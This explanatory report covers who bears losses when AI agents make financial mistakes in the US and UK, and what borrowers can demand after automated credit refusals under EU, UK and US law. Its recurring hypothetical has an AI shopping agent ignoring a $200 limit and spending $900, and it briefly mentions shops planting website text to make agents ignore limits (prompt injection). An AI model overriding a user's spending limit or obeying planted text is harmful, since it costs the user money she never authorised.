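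The CFPB is also reconsidering who may act as a customer's authorised representative, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). A narrow definition could exclude the companies that run AI agents, even when the customer wants to use one, while a broad definition could require banks to share data with suppliers they consider careless.

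In the meantime, a determined customer could switch to one of the smaller banks that are giving agents access to accounts, as Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. Many won't, just as they never got round to moving their savings.

The banks' own agents will provide better evidence of the banks' motives than the blocks have. Beliūnas says banks are already negotiating to sell access to outside agents, so some form of authorised payment may follow. A customer could then ask her bank's agent to move $10,000 to a competitor that pays 4%, and ask an outside agent with the same identification and limits to do the same. If the bank permits neither transfer, or makes only the outside agent's transfer slow and expensive, security would be a poor explanation.

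## Who is responsible when an AI agent makes a financial mistake?

In the United States, a customer whose AI agent spends too much will probably bear the loss, unless she had already told her bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. No court has ruled on such a case. In the UK, the bank has more to prove, but a customer who gave an agent her password may still bear the loss. In both countries, a financial firm remains responsible for mistakes it makes with its own AI.

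Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy her a winter coat for up to $200. The agent buys one for $900 and pays from her bank account, and she finds out when the coat arrives.

### What she owes the shop

She probably owes the shop the full $900. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The shop received an order at its listed price and could not have known about the $200 limit.

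Her position would be stronger if the shop had known about the limit, or had planted text on its website to make the agent ignore that limit. The Act also lets her cancel a purchase if she made an error while using a shop's software, provided the software gave her no chance to correct the error and she promptly returns the goods. That rule covers her own errors, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers her agent's.

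In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The trades stood because the programmer on the side that profited had not known of the other side's mistake.

If an AI agent buys a coat its user didn't want, her simplest remedy is to send it back. US federal law gives her no general right to return an online purchase, so she depends on the shop's policy, while a British customer can normally cancel within 14 days of delivery. Neither the policy nor the right to cancel helps if the agent bought a non-refundable flight or paid a stranger.

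### When is a bank payment unauthorised?

If the shop refuses, she can ask her bank to refund the money. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits her losses from an unauthorised transfer. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The coat is arguably a benefit, even though she didn't want one at that price.

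The rule also makes an exception for people to whom the customer gave a means of access, such as a card or password. Their transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer have permission. The official commentary makes the customer fully liable when a relative or colleague with such access goes beyond what the customer allowed. A man who lends his daughter his card to withdraw $200 therefore bears the loss if she withdraws $900.

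It's unclear how this applies to software, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent as a tool, so that the woman made the payment herself, or treat the agent's supplier as the person to whom she gave access. She would lose either way. She would have a better argument if she had connected the agent through a permission limited to $200, because she would never have given it the means to spend $900. As Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna*, no court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has given access.

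The outcome also depends on when she tells the bank. If the agent had her password, the likely results under Regulation E are:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| She told nobody before the agent spent $900 | The customer |
| She disconnected the agent in its own app on Monday but didn't tell the bank, and it spent $900 on Tuesday | The customer |
| She told the bank on Monday, and the agent spent $900 on Tuesday | The bank |
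| A thief stole her password from the agent's supplier and spent $900 | The bank, except for up to $50 if she reported the theft promptly |

"Promptly" means within two business days of learning about the theft. After that, her share can rise to $500, and she can lose more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days. If she disputes a transfer, the bank must legally prove that it was authorised. These protections don't cover business accounts.

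If a user disputes a purchase made by her AI agent, she would be in a better position with a credit card than a debit card, because she can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left her account. US federal rules also cap her liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had apparent authority, meaning that her own conduct made it reasonable for others to believe she had given permission. A shop that receives valid card details from her agent could easily believe that.

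She can dispute a credit card charge on other grounds, such as the coat never arriving or not being the one the agent ordered. But if the $900 coat matches its description, she has little basis for a dispute. She might have a stronger case if she refuses the parcel, because the rules also cover goods the customer has not accepted. State law determines what counts as acceptance.

### The banks' new terms

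Several large US banks have rewritten their terms to make customers explicitly responsible for the loss. Wells Fargo states in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), its summary of the change, that it may treat an outside AI tool's requests as the customer's own.

*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a section of the bank's rule under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not review what agents do, and the customer is responsible even if someone has manipulated the agent through prompt injection. The rule's definition of an agent is broad enough to cover a simple bookkeeping script.

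Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), a customer who appoints a delegate, such as a relative, is responsible for all the delegate's transactions, including ones the customer did not want. But a human delegate has a separate username and password, and the bank offers tools to limit what the delegate can do. Neither safeguard applies to an AI agent that logs in with the customer's own password.

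The customer must also keep evidence that she ended an agent's access and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair reason to require notice, but requiring proof goes further than Regulation E, under which telling the bank is enough. Colliander also reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove she told the agent to stop but it carries on.

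JPMorgan's terms make customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts responsible for all losses, even when the agent does something they did not intend. Citi treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer, and holds the customer responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. Citi's terms do not apply to its own agents. Citizens has emailed customers a similar warning. PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi to restrict transfers and payments by AI tools it has not authorised, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

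A bank cannot use a contract to raise a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer above the limits in Regulation E. Citi's term on hacking therefore looks hard to enforce when a thief uses a stolen password, because the customer never gave the thief access. The term may still save the bank money, because customers who read that they are liable may never ask for the refunds they are owed.

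### The argument over who should bear the loss

The banks argue that the customer, not the bank, chose the agent, and that they can't see what the customer told it. A bank that had to refund the customer every time an agent overspent would be insuring software it did not build, and might have to take the customer's word for what the spending limit was. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, puts the responsibility on AI developers, who he says are handling people's money like children with a new toy.

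In an older dispute about payment scams, the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, argued that banks should bear more of the losses because they design the payment systems and can do more than their customers to prevent fraud. The same reasoning applies to agents if a bank could offer a connection that enforces a $200 limit and chooses not to. It is weaker if the bank offers such a connection and the customer shares her password anyway.

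Some officials agree with Demchak. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

California is examining whether the banks' terms are unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). The state has not announced a finding. Its power over these banks is limited because Wells Fargo, Citi, JPMorgan, PNC and Citizens operate under national charters. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state can sue a national bank to enforce state law but cannot supervise it.

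Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to lead to litigation, but customers' own disputes may resolve few of the open legal questions. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions. An arbitrator can award the woman her money, but the decision does not bind anyone else. Regulators are therefore more likely than customers to get those questions answered.

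### What the agent's supplier owes

The supplier made the software that ignored the limit, but its contract usually makes it difficult for the customer to recover the loss. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under such a cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $700 the agent overspent.

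She could try to get around the contract by suing for negligence or a defective product. But American courts often reject such claims when the only harm is lost money, rather than injury or damaged property. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software but also excludes purely financial losses.

The supplier might still refund her to protect its reputation, and regulators can act against a company whose agent exceeds its advertised spending limit, but neither gives her a dependable right to the $700.

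### The position in the UK

Suppose a woman in Leeds has an AI agent that spends £900 instead of £200. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in a form agreed with the bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record that somebody used her login is not necessarily enough to prove she consented. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and she loses at most £35.

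She can lose this protection if she failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep her security details safe. Typing her password into an agent's app may well count. UK banks must also run extra identity checks on many online payments, so her bank would often ask her to approve a payment like the £900 one. If she tapped "approve" without reading the request, she still authorised the payment.

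British courts do not appear to have decided what happens when a customer properly consented to the agent's access but the agent exceeded a limit she had given only to the agent. If the bank had agreed to enforce the £200 limit, as it can for recurring payments through open banking, her case would be much stronger.

The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. If a bank knew from testing that its agent sometimes ignored spending limits, releasing it without a fix would probably breach the duty. A customer cannot sue over the breach itself but can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The duty helps customers much less if they use an outside agent that the bank doesn't know about.

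The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm. If one of those parts breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of it if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament created the regime after the financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by saying they didn't know what was happening below them.

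An executive cannot avoid responsibility by blaming complicated technology or an outside supplier. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to check properly that a supplier was ready. The case involved ordinary software, but a manager who buys an AI agent has the same duty to check it. However, the fine came five years after the failure, and fining a manager doesn't compensate customers.

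### Why chatbot users may have nowhere to complain

The UK's financial ombudsman and compensation scheme cover financial firms that regulators have authorised. The compensation scheme pays customers when such a firm fails and can't pay what it owes. The supplier of a general-purpose chatbot is usually not an authorised firm, so its users can't turn to either one, even if the chatbot gave the same bad advice as a bank's chatbot.

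Suppose a man moves his pension into a single company's shares on a chatbot's recommendation and loses half of it. If his pension provider supplied the chatbot, he can complain to the provider and then to the ombudsman. If it was a general-purpose chatbot, he would have to sue its supplier. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, but he would need to show that the supplier fell short, and probably pay a lawyer. He could still complain about the company that carried out his order, but it may have done what he asked. Most adults in the UK survey described earlier did not know that they would lack formal recourse.

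A supplier that gives personal investment advice as a business may need authorisation. It isn't settled when a general-purpose chatbot counts as giving such advice. Even if a regulator decided that the supplier had broken the law by operating without authorisation, the man would not automatically be able to take his complaint to the ombudsman.

### Does responsibility disappear when a machine decides?

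The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that a machine can make a mistake for which no one is responsible. People are usually to blame only for things they could control or foresee, and the makers of a machine that learns may be unable to do either. On this view, it might be unjust to blame anyone if an AI agent mistakenly bought a $900 coat.

This argument is stronger for moral blame than for deciding who should pay. The law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee, such as when an employer compensates someone injured by a careless employee. Air Canada made a version of the argument after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to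 pay. Bank of America also had to compensate the people whose benefit cards its fraud filter had wrongly frozen.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said that it does not plan separate rules for AI, because firms are already accountable for their decisions under its existing rules, however they make them. When a lender's own system wrongly refuses a loan, the lender is the party to challenge.

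With consumer-side agents, responsibility may fall on someone with little control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame the human nearest to an automated system for failures that person could hardly have prevented. The banks' terms could put customers in this position because they make a customer formally responsible for supervising her agent, even when it spends $900 while she is asleep.

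### Proving who caused the loss

A customer with a good legal claim still has to show what went wrong, and other companies hold most of the evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction was ambiguous | The conversation | The customer and the supplier |
| The model ignored a clear limit | The agent's log and the model version | The supplier |
| The shop planted misleading text | The page as the agent saw it | The supplier, if it kept a copy |
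| The bank failed to enforce a limit | The permission and payment records | The bank |

She could give the agent the same instruction again, but the result would prove little, because the model or the shop's page may have changed since. A mistake can also have several causes, for example if the shop's page was misleading and a better model would have noticed.

A signed record of the limit would show whether the agent exceeded it, though not why. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a more general solution, an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's error. A shopping agent probably would not have counted as high-risk. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

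### Ways to share the loss

Suppose the woman cannot return the coat, and it is worth only $200 to her, so somebody has to lose $700. The main approaches would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Who bears the $700 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The banks' terms | The customer | The supplier has less reason to prevent the mistake |
| The supplier pays when its agent exceeds a clear limit | The supplier | Small suppliers may be unable to pay |
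| The bank refunds her and recovers the money from whoever was at fault | Usually the supplier | The bank may have no contract with the supplier |
| Firms split the loss equally | The bank and the supplier, $350 each | Careful firms pay as much as careless ones |

The UK already uses versions of the last two. When an authorised payment service makes an unauthorised payment from a customer's account, the bank refunds the customer, and the service must compensate the bank if the service was responsible. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have equally split refunds of up to £85,000 for many payment scams. The scam rules apply only when a fraudster deceived the customer, so they would not cover an agent's mistake if no fraud was involved.

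Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the coat example, that is probably the supplier, which could use a few lines of ordinary code to check the total against the $200 limit before paying. If one purchase in 10,000 went over its limit by $700, refunds would cost the supplier an average of seven cents per purchase. The real rate may be lower, since models in the shopping experiment described earlier almost never exceeded a stated budget.

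By the same reasoning, the bank would have to pay if it had agreed to enforce the limit, or if she had already told it to block the agent. She would bear the loss if she had written "about $200, or more if it's really nice". Supplier liability would tempt some customers who regret a purchase to claim that they had set a lower limit. The supplier can defend itself by keeping a record of the conversation, so it would have a reason to preserve the evidence that customers now struggle to get.

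None of these rules would help the woman whose agent bought £54 travel insurance without cancellation cover. The agent stayed under her £60 limit, the insurer sold the policy it had described, and the bank made a payment she had allowed. She could recover the cost of her cancelled holiday only if the supplier also had a duty to ask what mattered to her. That duty is much harder to write into a rule than a spending limit.

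## What can a customer demand after an automated decision?

When a lender's software rejects a loan application in the European Union or the United Kingdom, the customer can generally demand an explanation and a review by a person. In the United States, the lender must give its reasons but doesn't have to reconsider. Customers have no right to the loan itself in any of these places.

Suppose the bereaved woman applies online to borrow 5,000 euros, pounds or dollars. A credit agency gives her a low score, and the lender's software refuses her within seconds. The agency's file is accurate, since she did miss two payments in the month her father died.

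| What she asks for | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That the lender refused her and that software assessed her | That the lender made an automated decision about her | That the lender refused her, but not that software did it |
| Reasons | How her data led to the result | Information about the decision and its logic | The main specific reasons |
| Review by a person | Yes | Yes | No general right |
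| A changed decision | She can contest the refusal, but the lender may uphold it | She can contest the refusal, but the lender may uphold it | She can correct errors in her credit report and apply again |

The table applies only if no employee had a real say in the decision before the refusal was sent. If one did, a UK customer may lose the right to a review, but most EU borrowers keep it under a directive that took effect in November 2026.

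### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 applies when a firm makes a decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, and the decision has legal consequences for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing an online loan application has such an effect.

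In its SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, read the article as a ban on such decisions. A firm can therefore break it even if nobody complains, although the words "right not to be subject to" might suggest that people have to object first.

The ban has three exceptions. A firm may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant have a person intervene, explain their own point of view and contest the decision. Firms may use sensitive data in these decisions only with the customer's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

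Much automated lending is therefore lawful in the EU despite the ban. Lenders can still struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract, because an employee could assess the same application, though more slowly. If the lender relies on consent instead, the applicant must be free to refuse.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so each company can send the customer to the other. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, faced this problem after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

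The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because lenders generally don't have the details. In Germany, according to the referring court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

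The ruling sets no percentage for when a lender draws strongly on a score. A lender whose software refuses everyone below a cut-off clearly does, but one whose officers read the files and approve a third of low scorers may not. The CJEU did not outlaw credit scoring, but an agency whose scores count as decisions needs an exception of its own. The German court doubted that Germany's scoring law provided one, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

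### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

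In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives customers subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". A firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them an algorithm or describing every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The court thought it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result.

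For the bereaved woman, the explanation might be that she missed two payments in the past 12 months and that the lender would have approved her if she had missed none. She would then know which fact to address in her reply and could guess that the lender knew nothing about the funeral.

Firms often refuse to explain their scores to protect trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a firm making this argument must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

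### New rights for EU borrowers

A lender can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take a meaningful part in each decision. It may also claim that an employee did so when they only approved the software's recommendation, and an applicant would find that claim hard to disprove. The EU's new consumer credit directive partly solves this problem because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

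Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about this right, as Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages.

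Even after a review, the directive allows credit only when the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. The previous directive had no such limit (Library of Congress, 2023). A loan officer could treat the bereavement as evidence that the missed payments were exceptional, but he could not approve a loan she would probably fail to repay just because she badly needed the money.

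The new rules took effect on 20 November 2026, and Austria has passed a law to apply them, according to Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). In October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its law. Spain's delay matters to borrowers there because a directive generally binds private lenders only through national law.

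### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter duties for riskier systems, classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output and override them. Lenders will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act also gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

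For credit scoring, the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is less clear whether the delay also covers the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Systems already on the market can qualify for a further grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original Act, that period ends when the design changes significantly. For now, the woman has to rely on the GDPR and the credit directive.

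The credit-scoring category excludes AI that detects financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. One reason to treat fraud differently is that a detailed explanation could teach a thief how to avoid detection. But mistakenly freezing a customer's account can harm her more than refusing her a loan. She can still use Article 22 if the bank's software froze the account by itself and the effects were serious.

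### The UK's move from a ban to a right of challenge

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The ICO describes the reform as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The government calls it a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

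A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, or get the applicant's explicit consent, before automatically refusing an application. It must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to decisions made before they took effect.

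Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Suppose a lender's software reads an applicant's bank statements and lowers her score because of payments to a fertility clinic. If the lender is using information about her health, it needs her explicit consent. Without that consent, it must show a substantial public interest and must also show that the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. These limits apply even if the decision is only partly based on health information.

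UK courts may consider the two CJEU rulings but don't have to follow them, because both came after Brexit. A British applicant therefore can't be certain that a credit agency's score counts as a decision. But under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses her because of a credit agency's information must generally tell her so and name the agency.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

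UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. In its draft guidance, the ICO says the reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The review has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. The firm should record what the reviewer did.

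The overworked loan officer described earlier would probably fail this test because he lacks the relevant data. The refusal would still count as automated, so the applicant would keep her safeguards. The firm must also consider how much the decision relies on profiling, since a complicated profile makes it harder for a reviewer to question the result.

If the officer reads her whole file and refuses her after careful thought, the decision is no longer solely automated under this test, and these rules give her no right to a second review. That is reasonable if he knew about the bereavement and considered it. But her file may not have mentioned it, in which case she could have told a second reviewer about it.

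For the rules to apply, the decision must also significantly affect the customer. The ICO says that freezing someone's bank account can qualify. The effect of the same decision may vary between customers, so the ICO advises firms that can't reliably tell who would be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. For example, an automatic cut to a credit limit may not trouble a customer who never uses her card, but it could leave another unable to buy food before payday.

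Lenders do not yet have the final guidance. The ICO will withdraw the older version only when it has finished the new one, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The regulator is also preparing a statutory code of practice, which it will take into account when enforcing the law. In October it asked companies how they apply data protection law to AI agents, including how they keep logs and decide which company is legally responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers matter to customers, who need to know which company must respond when several were involved in a decision.

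### Reasons without a review in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals, whether or not the decision was automated. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days.

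The reasons must be specific. Telling the woman that she failed to reach the required score wouldn't be enough, but telling her that she had recent missed payments would be. Some of the language models described earlier listed "other" as the reason for refusing applicants, which would not meet this standard by itself.

Because the duty also covers human decisions, a lender can't escape it by adding a token reviewer. The applicant doesn't have to prove, or even suspect, that software rejected her application. In these respects the American rule protects her better than Article 22.

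She can do little with the reasons once she has them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and tell her she can get a free copy. She can dispute errors, which the agency must usually investigate within 30 days, but her report contains none. She could call the lender and explain about her father, but federal law doesn't require anyone there to reconsider.

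### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has kept the duty to give reasons while weakening the rules against discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB then proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

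The bureau adopted the change in April 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The change took effect on 21 July. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The bureau's new reading of the federal lending law could make it harder to challenge a model that uses a college's default rate and penalises Black applicants as a result. Under that reading, the variable's effect alone would not make it illegal, but a lender still could not deliberately use it as a substitute for race. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule also severely weakens the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

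Courts may strike down the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that judges may disagree with the bureau's interpretation. Since 2024, US courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. States can also enforce their own anti-discrimination laws.

### California's rules and the gap for financial data

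From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will go further than federal law on automated decisions. The rules will cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in important matters, including lending. A business must notify people before it uses such software on them and explain a decision if they ask. It must also let them opt out, unless it qualifies for an exception, for example by offering an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

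California's new rules would probably not cover the refused applicant, although on paper they offer most of what she could demand in Europe. The state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That generally includes what a person gives a lender when applying for a household loan. The California law also exempts many uses of credit reports.

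The federal privacy law covers only financial products for personal, family or household use. A self-employed Californian may therefore have stronger rights over an automated refusal if she wants a loan for a business van than if she wants one for a family van.

### Do people use these rights, and do they help?

No regulator appears to publish how many refused borrowers ask for a human review, or how often the review changes the decision. Without those figures, nobody can say whether these rights lead to many mistakes being corrected. The available evidence is on related questions, and it is mixed.

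Correcting the data behind a decision can help. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission guided 1,001 people through their credit reports. About 26% found an error that might have mattered, 21% disputed an error and got an agency to change a report, and 13% saw their credit score change. People without that guidance might find fewer errors or give up sooner. The study doesn't show what happens when a customer accepts that the record is correct but disputes the lender's judgement.

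Explanations are less certain to help. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) gathers several recent criticisms, including a Polish legal scholar's view that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction" and German researchers' finding that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. These methods generally describe how a model used its inputs. They can show the woman that her missed payments lowered her score, but not whether people who miss payments after a bereavement usually recover.

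The explanation could still be useful because she has the missing fact herself. Once she knows that the two payments decided the outcome, she can send the lender a death certificate and her record of payments since. Whether this changes the decision depends on the reviewer. The experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that a person who only rereads the same file will decide better than the software.

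Many people may never learn that they can challenge an automated decision. The ICO found that many employers make solely automated decisions without recognising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An employer that doesn't know it has made such a decision is unlikely to tell an applicant how to challenge it. The finding concerns recruitment. Lenders may understand their systems better, since they have used scoring models for decades.

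Enforcement can be slow even when the penalty is severe. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for using software that automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, but the European Data Protection Board did not publish *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* until October 2026. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to comply, but it doesn't repay the drivers' lost income.

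OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. CK won a final court decision in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, and the Viennese authority responsible for enforcing the decision accepted that the company had done enough. She was still in court in 2025. Both cases clarified the law for everyone else, but few people would pursue a phone contract for that long or could afford to.

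Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the UK regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and compare its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin". A regulator with limited staff has to choose its cases, but a right to challenge a decision is worth less if a lender can expect no consequences for ignoring the challenge.

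### The case for looser rules

Supporters of looser rules can point out that a ban on automated decisions applies even when automation does no harm. Software gives most applicants an answer within seconds and makes small loans cheaper to process. Some of the evidence on US business lending suggests that it can also treat people more fairly than a loan officer does. If the law discourages automation, a lender may add to its costs by hiring people who approve whatever the software recommends without using their own judgement.

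The cost of human review matters most for small loans. Suppose a company earns €1 by letting someone pay for a €40 pair of shoes in instalments. If an employee costs €30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs €5, which is the profit on five such purchases. Handelsverband, the Austrian retailers' association, welcomes the EU directive's protection against excessive debt but warns of high administrative costs and less freedom in how people pay.

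Critics reply that a right to challenge a decision leaves the customer to discover the mistake. A ban makes the firm justify automation before anyone complains, and lets a regulator act against the whole system. According to Rijo, the European Commission has nevertheless tried to move away from reading Article 22 as a ban.

To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, and ten-minute reviews correct half of the wrong refusals they cover. For simplicity, assume reviewers never approve anyone they should refuse.

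| When a person reviews the refusal | Reviews | Hours of work | Mistakes corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, before it goes out | 10,000 | 1,667 | 250 | 6.7 |
| On request, and 4% of everyone asks | 400 | 67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| On request, and 20% of the wrongly refused ask but only 4% of the others | 480 | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |

If people ask for a review at random, a right of challenge is no more efficient than reviewing every decision. It costs less only because it leaves 490 of the 500 mistakes in place. It is much more efficient when mainly people with good grounds ask, although 450 people are still wrongly refused. People with good grounds are more likely to ask if the lender has told them which facts counted against them.

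For ordinary loans, EU and UK rules differ less than their opposite starting points suggest. Both let software refuse an applicant, and both let the applicant ask for a person to review the decision. Neither has the US practice of routinely sending applicants specific reasons for a refusal. A lender could combine human review with specific reasons by stating the decisive facts in every refusal and including a link for sending new information to an employee who can approve the loan. The applicant could then reply the same evening, before giving up or borrowing elsewhere at a higher price.
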